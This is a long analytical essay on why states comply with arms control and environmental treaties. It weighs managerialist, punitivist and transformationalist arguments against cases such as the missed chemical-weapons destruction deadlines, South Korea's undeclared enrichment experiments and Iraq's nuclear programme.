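Downs and colleagues, the leading critics of the managerialists, set out the school's objections to sanctions before replying to them. Sanctions are expensive for the states that impose them. A state that retaliates by breaking the treaty too hurts the members that have complied, and may not hurt the violator enough to change its behaviour. The retaliating state may also need the violator's support later, and a long exchange of retaliation can do more damage than a technical breach.

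Sanctions also raise a problem of legitimacy. They work best against states that are poor or politically weak, and only major powers can impose them alone. Chayes and Chayes therefore regarded unilateral sanctions as deeply suspect. Their argument also implies that, in a system built on sanctions, a major power that breaks a treaty has little to fear except from another major power.

Any party can demand an explanation from any other, so jawboning can be used on a major power. Technical and financial aid, however, does little for a government that already has the money and expertise to comply. For a major power, the managerialist programme consists mostly of settling disputes and sharing information.

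Some of the managerialists' own examples involve coercion. Chayes and Chayes recount that American pressure in the 1970s ended South Korean and Taiwanese programmes to build plants for reprocessing nuclear fuel. After long and fruitless appeals, Japan agreed to a temporary halt to whaling when the United States threatened trade sanctions. Japan also went along with the endangered species convention's ban on the ivory trade after hints of American trade sanctions and a threat to move the next conference away from Kyoto. Chayes and Chayes allow for coercion in egregious cases, but the whaling and ivory cases concerned activities that Japan could lawfully have continued by opting out, or that persuasion had failed to stop. In all of these examples, a much stronger state applied the pressure.

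### The orchestra that plays easy pieces

Downs and colleagues accepted that states generally comply with treaties and rarely use sanctions, but rejected the conclusion that treaties don't need enforcement. They explained why with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed music teaching.

Managerialists cite high compliance with treaties as evidence that enforcement matters little, but violations may be rare because states choose treaties that require little of them. Suppose a critic attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras have cut their rehearsals by 75%, and fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. She hears few mistakes in either place and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. She can learn very little about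 the effect of the cuts from counting mistakes until she allows for the difficulty of the pieces.

Governments choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect the parties to break continually. High compliance may mean that states will keep any treaty without enforcement, or it may mean that they sign only treaties that need little of it. This selection problem matters for policy because deeper treaties need a stronger threat to hold them together, as Downs and colleagues illustrate with a model of tariffs. If states sign only easy treaties, advice to neglect enforcement would keep them from moving to deeper ones.

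Chayes and Chayes give an example that fits this objection. Members of the whaling convention fully complied with their catch quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Chayes and Chayes knew that states can comply with a treaty that is ineffective, but defended compliance as a fair first approximation of effectiveness. The approximation is weakest where governments have kept a treaty's demands low to make compliance easy.

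### Testing the objection on arms agreements

To find out which explanation fits arms control, Downs and colleagues examined the agreements the United States had made since 1945. If enforcement is irrelevant, many treaties without it should have changed the parties' behavior substantially. If enforcement matters, treaties without it should be either shallow, requiring little change, or often broken. Since the researchers agreed that violations were infrequent, they expected to find shallow treaties.

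Many of the agreements on their list, such as the hot line between Washington and Moscow, did not require anyone to give up weapons. Five that limited or cut major forces are more informative:

| Agreement | Signed | Main limit or cut | What it still allowed, or how deep it went |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | Froze launchers for intercontinental missiles | More submarine-launched missiles on both sides, and better missiles and launchers |
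| SALT II | 1979 | Cut launchers and bombers | 40% more intercontinental missiles with multiple warheads by 1985 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987 | Eliminated intermediate- and shorter-range missiles | Removed whole classes of weapon |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty | 1990 | Cut conventional forces | Dramatic reductions |
| START | 1991 | Cut strategic nuclear forces | About 30% fewer missiles and bombers, and 40% fewer warheads |

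The SALT agreements fit the selection argument well. Jozef Goldblat, a historian of arms control, saw a "remarkable compatibility" between SALT II's limits and the forces both sides already planned to build. Good compliance with such a shallow treaty is weak evidence about whether it needed enforcement.

The INF, CFE and START treaties are harder for a punitivist to explain, because they required deep cuts but made no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues conceded that deep treaties without enforcement exist, but they doubted that these three were as deep as they looked. A treaty's depth is measured against what the parties would have done without it, and here that estimate was based on the behaviour of a Soviet system that no longer existed. Downs and colleagues wrote that nobody would measure the depth of the NATO alliance by comparing Germany's behaviour during the war with its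 behaviour afterwards.

This explanation works better for START than for the INF Treaty, which the two governments signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. Soviet policy was already changing under Mikhail Gorbachev, so the right comparison is uncertain, but that does not make the INF Treaty evidence for the selection argument. Without the three deep treaties, the test rests heavily on the two SALT agreements. The test shows that selection could account for good compliance in arms control, but not that deep arms treaties fail without penalties.

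A treaty without a penalty clause may still have been backed by enforcement. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai read Downs and colleagues' work as showing that the expectation of punishment for any dramatic breach helped sustain some US–Soviet agreements. Downs attributed much of the disagreement over enforcement to definitions, because international lawyers tend to look for formal provisions, while political economists like him also count informal penalties. A lawyer may therefore call the response to Krasnoyarsk management, while a political economist calls it enforcement.

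Downs and colleagues expected managerialists to object that security differs from trade and the environment, but they argued that the pattern looks similar there. Members of the European Community strengthened their court's power to monitor and punish violations as they deepened their integration. The Mediterranean countries reached consensus on a pollution plan by removing any meaningful limit on dumping and leaving out enforcement, and pollution then increased.

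### Honest failures and convenient excuses

Even if selection distorts compliance rates, managerialists could still be right about why the remaining violations happen. Downs and colleagues tested this on the Washington Naval Treaty. Its negotiators left terms such as "naval base" undefined, and the ambiguity contributed to disputes over Japan's fortification of Pacific islands. But ambiguity cannot explain why the Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* each exceeded their announced size by 20%. Nor can a lack of capacity, since a navy that can build an oversized cruiser can also build a smaller one.

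Downs also argued that ambiguity and incapacity are often choices. Negotiators may leave wording vague because they cannot agree but still want the political credit for a treaty. A government can later excuse a violation by claiming it misunderstood the wording. States would be eager to clear up accidental ambiguity and would usually succeed, but if the ambiguity began as a disagreement they could not resolve, a second negotiation is likely to stall at the same point.

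Chayes and Chayes agreed that negotiators use vague wording to hide disputes. Governments can sometimes settle a question of interpretation later, as they did with the silo shelters, but the Krasnoyarsk dispute dragged on for years because the Soviet Union was defending an excuse that it eventually abandoned. How quickly a government accepts a reasonable clarification may therefore be better evidence of its intentions than its original conduct.

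Capacity is also partly a choice. Leaders decide how many inspectors to hire and how closely to supervise them, and officials may find it easier to do less than they could. Downs observed that politicians often find more capacity for oversight once a scandal has roused voters. Financial help therefore creates moral hazard. If states respond to noncompliance with money, the recipient and others watching may conclude that violations pay, or at least that compliance is less urgent than they had thought.

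A managerialist can design aid to reduce this risk. The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in advance to help developing countries with the extra costs of complying, so a country did not have to break the treaty to qualify. It is harder to deal with a government that might have complied without help but exaggerates its difficulties to get it.

The two schools come closest to agreeing on transparency as a remedy. Chayes and Chayes argued that a high chance of discovery deters violations even without sanctions, because it lowers the gain a violator can expect. This is plausible when the gain depends on secrecy, as with a hidden missile force meant to take a rival by surprise. Downs and colleagues replied, using Iklé's point about detection, that if the violator loses its advantage only because its rival builds more missiles, the deterrent is the rival's reaction rather than discovery itself.

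Managerialists also answer the charge that their treaties are shallow by arguing that states can start with modest obligations and tighten them. Chayes and Chayes point to the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which required little more than cooperation in research. Two years later governments agreed to halve consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely by the same date. A weak first treaty therefore need not stay weak, though this example does not show that weak first treaties cause stronger ones, since the scientific evidence of damage also became much firmer in those years.

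### Combining enforcement with help

Later researchers tried to combine the two schools. Tallberg's *Paths to Compliance* examined enforcement and management together in the European Union. Urpelainen's *Enforcement and capacity building in international cooperation* (2010) presented a game-theoretic model in which a rich donor gives aid to a poor recipient in return for carrying out a policy. Because the recipient has limited capacity, the donor cannot tell whether a policy failed through disobedience or by mistake.

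How much the donor wants to build the recipient's capacity depends on the penalty. If the two sides suspend cooperation after each apparent failure, both lose the benefits of cooperation even when the failure was an accident, so both want fewer accidents. In a simple example that is not from Urpelainen's model, a failure occurs in 20% of the years in which the two cooperate, and each failure brings a one-year suspension. They lose about 17% of all years to suspensions. If training and equipment cut the failure rate to 5%, they lose only about 5%.

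If the donor can instead demand compensation for each apparent failure, accidents hurt it much less, so it has less reason to pay for training. In Urpelainen's model, such a donor builds capacity only if cooperation would otherwise be impossible. The choice of penalty therefore affects how much help states are willing to give, which may explain why governments often regard reciprocal suspension as legitimate even though it also harms the injured party.

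The model describes a rich state and a poor one, and two major powers would rarely need each other's aid, but the reasoning about suspension may still apply to them. If each would suspend its own compliance after an apparent violation, a mistake could end the treaty, so both have an interest in clear rules and reliable information.

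## The transformationalist case that treaties change what states want

Transformationalists expect a government's aims to change once it has taken part in a treaty for long enough, while punitivists and managerialists take those aims as given. If transformationalists are right, a treaty that requires almost nothing at first can still be worth having. Penalties may even do harm by driving away the governments whose aims most need to change.

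### How membership could change a government's aims

A government joins because membership requires little of it. Its officials then go to regular meetings, where they see new information and discuss a shared problem with people from other countries. Some of these officials come to believe that their country would gain from more cooperation than it first wanted, and they argue for this at home. The government accepts a stricter rule at the next round of talks, and the process repeats.

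In *Environmental Security and Freshwater Resources* (1997), Jutta Brunnée and Stephen Toope, two law professors in Canada, applied this thinking to rivers and lakes that cross borders. They doubted that states enter negotiations with clear and settled interests. Different parts of a government want different things, and states often discover their common interests only as they work together. Brunnée and Toope gave a large role to networks of experts who share an understanding of a problem, but saw that these networks could fail because some governments discourage their experts from taking part and poorer countries may not be able to afford it.

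Two of their examples show the contrast. India and Bangladesh's 1977 agreement covered little beyond how to divide the water of the Ganges, and it fell into disuse after 1985. The United States and Canada signed a narrow treaty on their boundary waters in 1909, but it set up a standing joint commission, and in the 1970s they agreed on much broader rules for water quality in the Great Lakes. This fits the theory, but the two countries were also rich and friendly, and might have reached the later agreements anyway.

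Brunnée (2003), in *The Kyoto Protocol*, later gave a fuller account of why participation should matter. She drew on constructivism, the international relations theory that states form their identities and interests by dealing with one another. She added the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's idea that rules earn respect when they are clear, consistent and possible to obey, and when officials follow them. Brunnée thought that rules made this way could win compliance without enforcement, but would also give enforcement a better foundation, so her version of the theory leaves room for penalties.

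### Four rules for designing a treaty

Downs, working with Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom, drew four design rules from the transformationalist literature:

1. Membership should be universal or nearly so. Reluctant states belong inside, because the treaty can't change their aims if they stay out.
2. The first duties should be soft, with few or no specific targets and deadlines, so that joining costs little.
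3. Decisions should need near unanimity, which assures each member that the others cannot tighten the treaty without its consent.
4. Members should avoid disputes and negotiate over failures instead of using coercion.

Transformationalists object that strong enforcement discourages states from joining treaties and makes those that do join more guarded. For the second objection, Downs cites Patrick Széll, a lawyer who wrote about monitoring treaty compliance. Officials have a reason to reveal less if they expect others to use their reports against them, but transformationalism relies on officials sharing information freely.

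Some writers extended the argument to vocabulary. Martti Koskenniemi, a Finnish international lawyer, asked in the title of a 1992 article on the Montreal Protocol whether to speak of "breach of treaty" or "non-compliance". A breach traditionally entitles the other parties to legal remedies, while noncompliance can go to a committee that looks for a solution. Brunnée and Toope worried that even "noncompliance" could turn a problem into a dispute. They preferred "implementation", which they considered "broad enough to encompass the progressive development of norms". In a 2024 opinion on climate change, however, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea used "breach" and "failure to comply" for the same conduct, according to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog.

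The Montreal Protocol's procedure is an example of the soft approach. A committee of ten member states reviews each case and tries to find an "amicable" solution. In 1995 it concluded that Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine might not comply the following year. Brunnée and Toope recount that four of them agreed to plans that combined steps towards compliance with outside help, and only Russia objected to the decision on its case. The procedure still involved some pressure, since a developing country that missed its obligations could lose its funding under the protocol.

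### Fourteen soft agreements and seven strict ones

To test the four rules, Downs and his colleagues went back to the fifty environmental agreements they had already scored for depth and enforcement. When signed, fourteen had every feature that transformationalists recommend. Seven had instead begun with fewer states and much stronger enforcement, and had admitted other states later.

The median strict agreement was 53% deeper than the median soft one, and nearly a third of the soft agreements appeared to have achieved nothing. A few like-minded neighbours can usually agree on more than a whole continent can, but the gap remained after adjusting for the number of members. The strict agreements also increased their membership by an average of 308%, which would take a group of six to about 24, so strong enforcement had not kept newcomers away as transformationalists had feared.

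These results are suggestive, but the sample is very small. With seven strict agreements, the median is the score of one of them, and "nearly a third" of fourteen is presumably four. Critics of the transformationalist model sorted and scored the agreements themselves, using the same crude depth scale as before, and first presented the figures in a conference paper. The growth figure also favors agreements that start small, because a treaty that nearly every state has already joined can hardly quadruple its membership.

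Downs's own objection to the managerialists also applies to this test. He argued that compliance rates mislead because states choose which treaties to sign. States also choose whether to found a small, strict agreement, and those that do probably wanted deep cooperation from the start. The strict agreements may therefore have gone deeper because of who joined them, and controlling for the number of members does not correct for this.

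Downs has a better argument about the drawbacks of waiting. In the 1950s, France and Germany went ahead with European integration without Britain, rather than looking for a treaty weak enough for Britain to accept and then trying to persuade it to go further. Downs doubted that integration would have moved as fast if they had waited. In his view, states should start with a small, strict agreement if they expect it to gain members faster than a broad, weak one would become stricter.

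Downs did not think that starting with a small agreement would always work. The agreement has to bring large benefits while the reluctant states are still outside it, and in security it may bring almost none. For example, a ban on missile-defence research that only developing countries had signed would achieve very little. In such cases, he thought it might be better to include every state, or to leave out no more than a handful of difficult ones.

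Security treaties that went ahead without important states have had mixed results. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began without China and India, and although China joined in 1992, India never has. Downs thought the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel land mines was worth having without China, India and Russia, because mines were a serious problem in many of the countries that were ready to sign. But in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave it, citing the threat from Russia. Two rival powers that want to limit each other's weapons can't start with a smaller group of states, because both must join from the outset.

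### Prices and technology as a rival explanation

A government's aims may change after it joins a treaty without the treaty being the cause. Downs cites research, much of it by economists, suggesting that preferences change mainly when relative prices do, often because of new technology. States around the North Sea banned oil-based drilling fluids after companies had developed water-based ones. The United States led the effort to ban ozone-depleting chemicals partly because its main producers, including DuPont, had developed substitutes and stood to gain from a ban. In arms control, reconnaissance satellites let each superpower observe the other's forces with less need for expensive and controversial ground inspections.

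Downs also doubted that members learn much that outsiders don't, because campaign groups and the press spread the same information everywhere. He added that discussion often changes nobody's mind, as in the talks between the two Koreas on unification and between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus.

The two explanations are harder to separate than this suggests. By Downs's own account, the chemical companies developed substitutes in response to growing evidence that their products were dangerous. A transformationalist could say that shared information started the change and that prices then made it affordable. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare treaty members with non-members that faced similar prices and technology. The comparison of fourteen soft and seven strict agreements did not do this.

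### When soft agreements become strict

The UN climate convention of 1992 is a good test because its design was close to what transformationalists recommend. By early 2003 it had 188 members, and its industrialised members had agreed only to "aim" to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. In 1997 the parties adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set specific emission limits for industrialised countries. This is the kind of progress the theory predicts.

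But Crossen (2003), in *Multilateral Environmental Agreements and the Compliance Continuum*, observes that once the targets were binding, the parties wanted a credible compliance system behind them. Rather than rely on discussion, they created a committee with one branch to help members and another to enforce the rules. Brunnée called the system the most elaborate yet produced by any environmental agreement. The soft convention may have helped states reach stricter commitments, but they then wanted enforcement, as Downs would expect. The United States, then the largest emitter, rejected the protocol in March 2001, and the other parties went ahead without it.

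The Nile has a similar history. Brunnée and Toope had planned to test their ideas there, in a region where poorer states were in conflict over water. The river's states later set up the Nile Basin Initiative, which had no procedure for settling disputes and did not require states to give notice of planned dams. When Ethiopia built a huge dam upstream of Sudan and Egypt, the initiative played no direct part in resolving the conflict. Research summarised by the International Water Law Project found that it still helped calm the dispute by collecting and sharing data.

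A binding agreement on the Nile has since come into force without Egypt and Sudan, and International Water Law Project's *Finally! the Nile Basin Cooperative Framework Agreement Enters into Force* urged them to join it. A 1959 treaty between the two countries had treated their shares of the water as established rights, so they had more to lose than the states upstream. Years of joint work had not persuaded them to accept that loss.

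### Fifty years of the Biological Weapons Convention

Of the three weapons treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) comes closest to the transformationalist design. Its membership is nearly universal, it has no penalties, and its members develop it through review conferences, which meet roughly every five years and work by consensus. Its one departure from the design is that it has banned a whole class of weapons from the start.

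*The Shortcomings of Indeterminacy in Arms Control Regimes* (2007) argues that vague obligations fundamentally weaken the Biological Weapons Convention. Whether work on a pathogen is legal depends largely on its purpose, and a laboratory may grow the same organism to develop a vaccine or a weapon. American aims had also changed before the treaty existed. The United States had given up its biological arsenal in 1969, and military officials already saw little use for such weapons on the battlefield or as a deterrent, so the ban required little change.

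The review process has had some success. The parties have repeatedly reaffirmed that the ban covers new biological agents, whatever technology produces them. Forty-two states had attached reservations to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons in war, and many withdrew their reservations after joining the BWC. A transformationalist can fairly count these withdrawals as members accepting stronger duties. But the states probably gave up little by withdrawing, since they had already promised not to possess biological weapons and so had no lawful way to use them.

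The process failed on verification, which would have required much more of the parties. They had debated the lack of verification since at least 1986, when they also agreed to exchange voluntary declarations about their laboratories and disease outbreaks. From 1994 a negotiating body called the Ad Hoc Group worked on a protocol that would have made declarations compulsory and provided for visits to facilities. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. Seven years of detailed discussion had not persuaded the most powerful member, and because the parties decided by consensus, its refusal was enough to block the protocol.

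Participation had not reformed the Soviet Union either, which attended the early review conferences while running a secret biological weapons programme.

Since 2001 the parties have mostly agreed on smaller steps, including regular expert meetings and the Implementation Support Unit. In 2022 they set up a working group to reconsider ways of strengthening the convention, including verification. At the end of 2026 the treaty still has no binding verification system. Transformationalists have not said how long persuasion should take, so they could answer any record of failure by saying that it needs more time.

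The United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol and the BWC protocol within a few months of each other. The other parties could save Kyoto because their emission cuts were still useful without American ones. The other BWC members did not adopt that protocol among themselves, and inspectors with no access to American laboratories would probably have reassured few of them.

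## Whether minor violations are accidents or choices

Managerialists see most violations as honest failures, while punitivists suspect many are choices. The disagreement matters most for minor violations, since almost nobody thinks advice alone will stop a state that is building a secret arsenal. Hughes found that the minor episodes he studied all led to consultation and cooperation, whatever response the treaty prescribed. The episodes included missed deadlines for destroying chemical weapons, secret nuclear experiments in South Korea and a Cuban accusation against the United States.

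### The missed deadlines for destroying chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) required its original members to destroy their chemical weapons by 29 April 2007, and allowed extensions to 29 April 2012 at the latest. *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Asada, 2014) recounts that in December 2006 the members extended the deadline for the United States and Russia to that final date. Libya also received an extension. All three states missed the 2012 date.

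| | Declared stock | Destroyed by end of 2011 | Completion date promised in 2012 | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | About 40,000 tonnes | 60% | December 2015 | September 2017 |
| United States | About 28,000 tonnes | 90% | September 2023 | July 2023 |
| Libya, mustard gas | 26 tonnes | About half | December 2013 | January 2014 |
| Libya, precursor chemicals | About 1,400 tonnes | 40% | December 2016 | November 2017 |

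Libya has the strongest case that its delay in destroying its chemical weapons was unintentional. A heating unit at its destruction plant broke down in February 2011, UN sanctions kept out replacement parts, and a civil war began. Russia had the world's largest stockpile and too little money to destroy it in the 1990s. In 2002 the G8 group of large economies promised to raise up to $20 billion over ten years for a programme that included chemical weapons destruction, but Russia still fell behind.

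The United States could not blame its delays on a lack of money. People living near its weapons depots opposed incinerators, and Congress barred the army from moving the weapons to other states. For the last two depots, in Colorado and Kentucky, the government chose chemical methods instead of incineration, and the plants took years to build. Asada notes that when the United States requested an extension in April 2006, it already warned that it did not expect to meet the 2012 deadline either.

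American officials had therefore expected the violation for six years. It resulted from several domestic decisions, each defensible, to put local consent and safety ahead of the deadline. Downs's point that capacity is partly a choice fits this case well. But the United States was not cheating in the ordinary sense, because it declared its stockpile and let inspectors watch the destruction.

The CWC also requires states to give the highest priority to public safety and the environment when destroying their weapons. Asada thought it unclear whether this duty could override the deadline, and observed that the United States had not explicitly relied on it. Koplow (2013), in *Train Wreck*, considered the excuses that international law allows, such as impossibility and events beyond a state's control, and concluded that none applied. In his view, neither the United States nor Russia had acted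 in bad faith, but both were in "material breach", a violation grave enough to let other parties suspend their own obligations.

### A new timetable instead of sanctions

The other members could have changed the treaty to move the deadline, but in 2010 they had warned against anything that might lead to rewriting it. They could also have turned to the sanctions in Article XII. According to Asada, the Executive Council did not regard that as viable. Instead, the Conference used its general powers to oversee the treaty, and on 1 December 2011 it adopted an arrangement that would take effect if the deadline passed. The terms are in the OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011):

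- Each of the three states had to finish in the shortest time possible and continue to pay the costs.
- It had to submit a detailed plan with a planned completion date.
- It had to report its progress at every regular session of the Executive Council and every year to the Conference. The OPCW's Director-General would report separately, using the inspectors' information.
- It had to invite delegations to visit its destruction sites and meet government officials.

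The decision set no penalty for missing the new dates and did not call the three states noncompliant. It attributed the delay to reasons "unrelated to the commitment of these States Parties". When the deadline passed, the OPCW's Executive Council "expressed its concern".

Asada classed the arrangement as an informal version of the noncompliance procedures in environmental treaties such as the Montreal Protocol. He took part in the final stage of the CWC negotiations and remembered no discussion of including such a procedure. The negotiators may have thought the provision for extensions was enough.

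Iran cast the only vote against the arrangement. The Executive Council approved it by 39 votes to 1, and the Conference by 101 to 1, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Sixteenth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2011). The United States, Russia and Libya all sat on the Council and voted in favour. Iran wanted the decision to recognise the noncompliance, report it to the United Nations and set a short deadline for destroying what remained. It also wanted a special conference to review progress.

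Iran's legal point was sound, though its hostility to the United States makes its motives suspect. The treaty set a final date for destroying chemical weapons, and a state that still had them after that date had broken the treaty. Nearly ten years later, the *Statement by the Delegation of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) to the OPCW still complained about the missed American deadline. At the same session, the members suspended some of Syria's rights, which The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological disarmament, describes as the first use of Article XII in the treaty's 24-year history.

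All three states eventually finished destroying their chemical weapons stockpiles. The OPCW's *Completion by Libya of the destruction of its chemical weapons stockpiles* (2018) records that Libya shipped its remaining precursor chemicals to a plant in Germany. Russia finished nearly two years after its promised date, and the head of the OPCW (2017) congratulated it on its professionalism and dedication. The United States destroyed its last chemical weapon, a sarin-filled rocket, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. That was more than eleven years after the treaty's deadline but before the date it had promised, as the U.S. Department of Defense pointed out.

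The members made no formal finding, used no treaty penalty and imposed no obvious consequences outside the treaty. The conduct did change, as a managerialist would predict, but it is less clear that the arrangement caused the change. The United States and Russia had been destroying their stocks for years before 2011, and the decision gave them no money or engineers. The reports and visits may mainly have reassured other members that the work was continuing.

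A penalty might have produced faster results if it had persuaded Congress to accept incinerators or spend more earlier. But losing votes or inspection rights at the OPCW would not have persuaded people in Kentucky to accept an incinerator, and it might have weakened American support for the organisation.

Koplow objected to the mild response for a different reason. He argued that the United States has a long-term interest in other countries meeting their treaty deadlines, and that it damaged this interest by quietly negotiating a way out. He wanted the United States to admit the breach publicly and accept the consequences. Revill and colleagues similarly warned that improvised responses to noncompliance are easier to attack when political tension is high.

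### South Korea's undeclared nuclear experiments

In August 2004 South Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that scientists at a state research institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. It did so after bringing into force an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported on the matter to its Board of Governors that November.

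South Korea's laser experiments had produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. It averaged 10.2% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and the highest level was 77%. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to less than 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%. In 1982 South Korean scientists had also separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms, more than 11,000 times as much, as roughly enough for a bomb.

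The scientists meant to enrich uranium and separate plutonium, although these quantities had no military value. South Korea's safeguards agreement clearly required it to report the nuclear material involved. The government said it had not authorised the work, and officials described the violation as technical. Yet South Korea had earlier turned down IAEA requests to visit the laser laboratory. With its large nuclear power industry, the country was certainly able to complete the declarations. A managerialist can argue at most that the government had too little control over its scientists.

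The Board expressed serious concern about the failure to report. It also noted that the quantities were not significant, that nothing suggested the experiments had continued, and that South Korea had cooperated with the investigation. It did not find South Korea in noncompliance or refer the case to the Security Council.

The Board avoided its duty under the IAEA's Statute to report the case to the Security Council by not making a finding. This case is the best support for Hughes's claim that states consult over small violations whatever the treaty text prescribes. The missed deadlines under the CWC are weaker support, because Article XII leaves that treaty's members much more discretion.

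The Board also had political reasons for leniency. South Korea is an American ally, and its diplomats lobbied against a referral. At the same session, the Board chose not to refer Iran either, which had just agreed to suspend its enrichment work. It would have been hard to explain referring South Korea to the Security Council over milligrams of uranium but not Iran, which had a far larger programme.

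The case provides little evidence about whether consultation changes conduct, since the experiments had ended before the IAEA learned of them. South Korea did become more open, but a punitivist could credit the threat of referral for that, in line with Downs's view of informal settlements.

### Cuba's accusation against the United States

In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of releasing *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages potatoes and other crops. An American crop-dusting aircraft had flown over Cuba in October 1996, and the crew of a Cuban airliner reported seeing it release a substance. Farmers in Matanzas province found the insect about two months later. The United States replied that the pilot had released smoke to make the aircraft visible to the airliner.

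Cuba requested a consultative meeting under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention, and the parties met in Geneva from 25 to 27 August 1997. Ian Soutar, a British diplomat, chaired the meeting and collected written views from governments. He reported that the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time had made a definite conclusion impossible. Raymond Zilinskas, a microbiologist who later studied the evidence, judged the allegation false. The insect had already been spreading through the Caribbean for about a decade.

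The meeting gave Cuba a hearing that the United States could not veto, unlike a Security Council investigation. But the two countries did not agree on what had come out of the aircraft, which illustrates a limit on consultation identified by Revill and colleagues. They thought consultation could establish common facts and settle minor technical questions when governments support the process.

The episode is weak evidence about minor violations. Nobody established that a violation had happened, so it shows only how states handle an accusation. Consultation is also what Article V prescribes, so the parties did not choose it over a harsher response.

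### What would separate scale from identity

Without Cuba, the remaining cases are missed deadlines and secret experiments. The United States and Russia are permanent members of the Security Council, and South Korea is under American protection. Hughes also found that permanent members and their allies generally escape punishment, so the mild responses could be due to these states' status or alliances rather than to how minor their violations were.

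Whether this violation was "small" also depends on how analysts measure scale. When the 2012 deadline passed, Russia still had about 15,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, more than ten times the stock that Syria declared a year later. Koplow accepted that the remaining weapons had little military significance, but he called the missed deadline "a blatant transgression" of one of the treaty's most basic rules. Calling the case small makes sense if scale means military gain or hostile intent, but if analysts judge scale partly by how calmly other states reacted, the finding becomes circular.

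A better test would be a minor violation by a state without a powerful protector. If other states responded with consultation, that would support the view that violations draw mild responses because they are small. If they punished the state, that would suggest that other violators had escaped punishment because of their identity.

The CWC offers two partial examples. Albania declared 16 tonnes of chemical weapons and had to destroy them by April 2007. According to Asada, it told the Executive Council only two days before the deadline that it would be late, and it never formally requested an extension. Its incinerator had reportedly burned out. Albania finished that July, and the members imposed no penalty. In 2011 and 2012, Libya's new government revealed chemical weapons that the country had never declared. The Executive Council urged other members to help destroy them. Neither state had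 a veto or a formal alliance with a permanent member, but both had American goodwill. The United States had paid for Albania's destruction programme, and NATO had helped Libya's new rulers take power.

Romania's case is a closer match to South Korea's. It is one of several in *Proliferation Alert!*, Trevor Findlay's 2015 study of how the IAEA reports noncompliance. In 1992 Romania's new government asked the agency to examine work done under the communist dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. His regime had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985, roughly a seventh of the South Korean amount. At the time of the 1992 request, Romania had no alliance with any major power.

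The Board found Romania in noncompliance and reported the case to the Security Council for information, but no punishment followed. This supports Hughes on penalties, since a weak and unprotected state escaped them too. It also shows that the Board can make a formal finding over a tiny quantity. South Korea avoided a finding for a larger amount of plutonium, as well as enriched uranium, and its alliance may have helped. Another plausible explanation for the difference is that Romania's new leaders had asked for the inspection and could blame a regime they had overthrown, so a finding did them little harm.

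Egypt is a more ambiguous example. In early 2005 the IAEA reported that Egypt had failed to declare some nuclear material and small-scale experiments. The Board again made no finding of noncompliance. Egypt had no defence treaty with the United States, but it received large amounts of American military aid.

The unprotected or partly protected states in these cases all escaped penalties, which is some evidence that scale itself matters. But they had also cooperated once the matter became known, so their openness could explain the mild response just as well. To rule that out, researchers would need a case in which a weak state committed a minor violation and then refused to answer questions about it.

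Such a case may be almost impossible to find, because refusal changes how other states see the violation. In 1992, the IAEA found inconsistencies in North Korea's account of a small amount of plutonium. After North Korea refused inspectors access to two sites that might have explained the inconsistencies, the IAEA's Board found it in noncompliance and referred it to the Security Council.

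## Whether punishment follows grave violations by weaker states, and whether it works

North Korea, Iraq and Iran are the grave cases under the NPT with the longest records. North Korea's began with a discrepancy over a small amount of plutonium and became one of the gravest when the government refused to let inspectors into two sites. All three governments hid work that could lead to a bomb, and none has a Security Council veto, so if penalties ever follow serious violations, they should have followed in these cases.

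### Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it had declared. Iraq was secretly learning to enrich uranium at the same time, partly in other buildings at the research centre the inspectors visited. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it also began rushing to extract bomb material from research-reactor fuel that the inspectors were counting. The Gulf War interrupted this work.

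Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only after Iraq had lost the war. In April 1991 Security Council Resolution 687 set the ceasefire terms. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and anything it could use to make nuclear weapons. A new UN Special Commission would oversee the disarmament, with the IAEA handling the nuclear part. The trade sanctions the Council had imposed over Kuwait would continue until the Council was satisfied that Iraq had complied.

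That June, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks loaded with enrichment equipment. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in early July, and on 18 July the IAEA's Board of Governors made the agency's first finding of noncompliance.

Coercion changed Iraq's conduct, though apparently not its government's ambitions. Inspectors destroyed its main nuclear plants and had removed the last of its weapons-usable uranium by early 1994, but until 1995 Iraq denied having had a biological weapons programme. American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion concluded that it had abandoned its nuclear programme in 1991, that Saddam Hussein's main aim had been to get the sanctions lifted, and that he hoped to rebuild his weapons afterwards.

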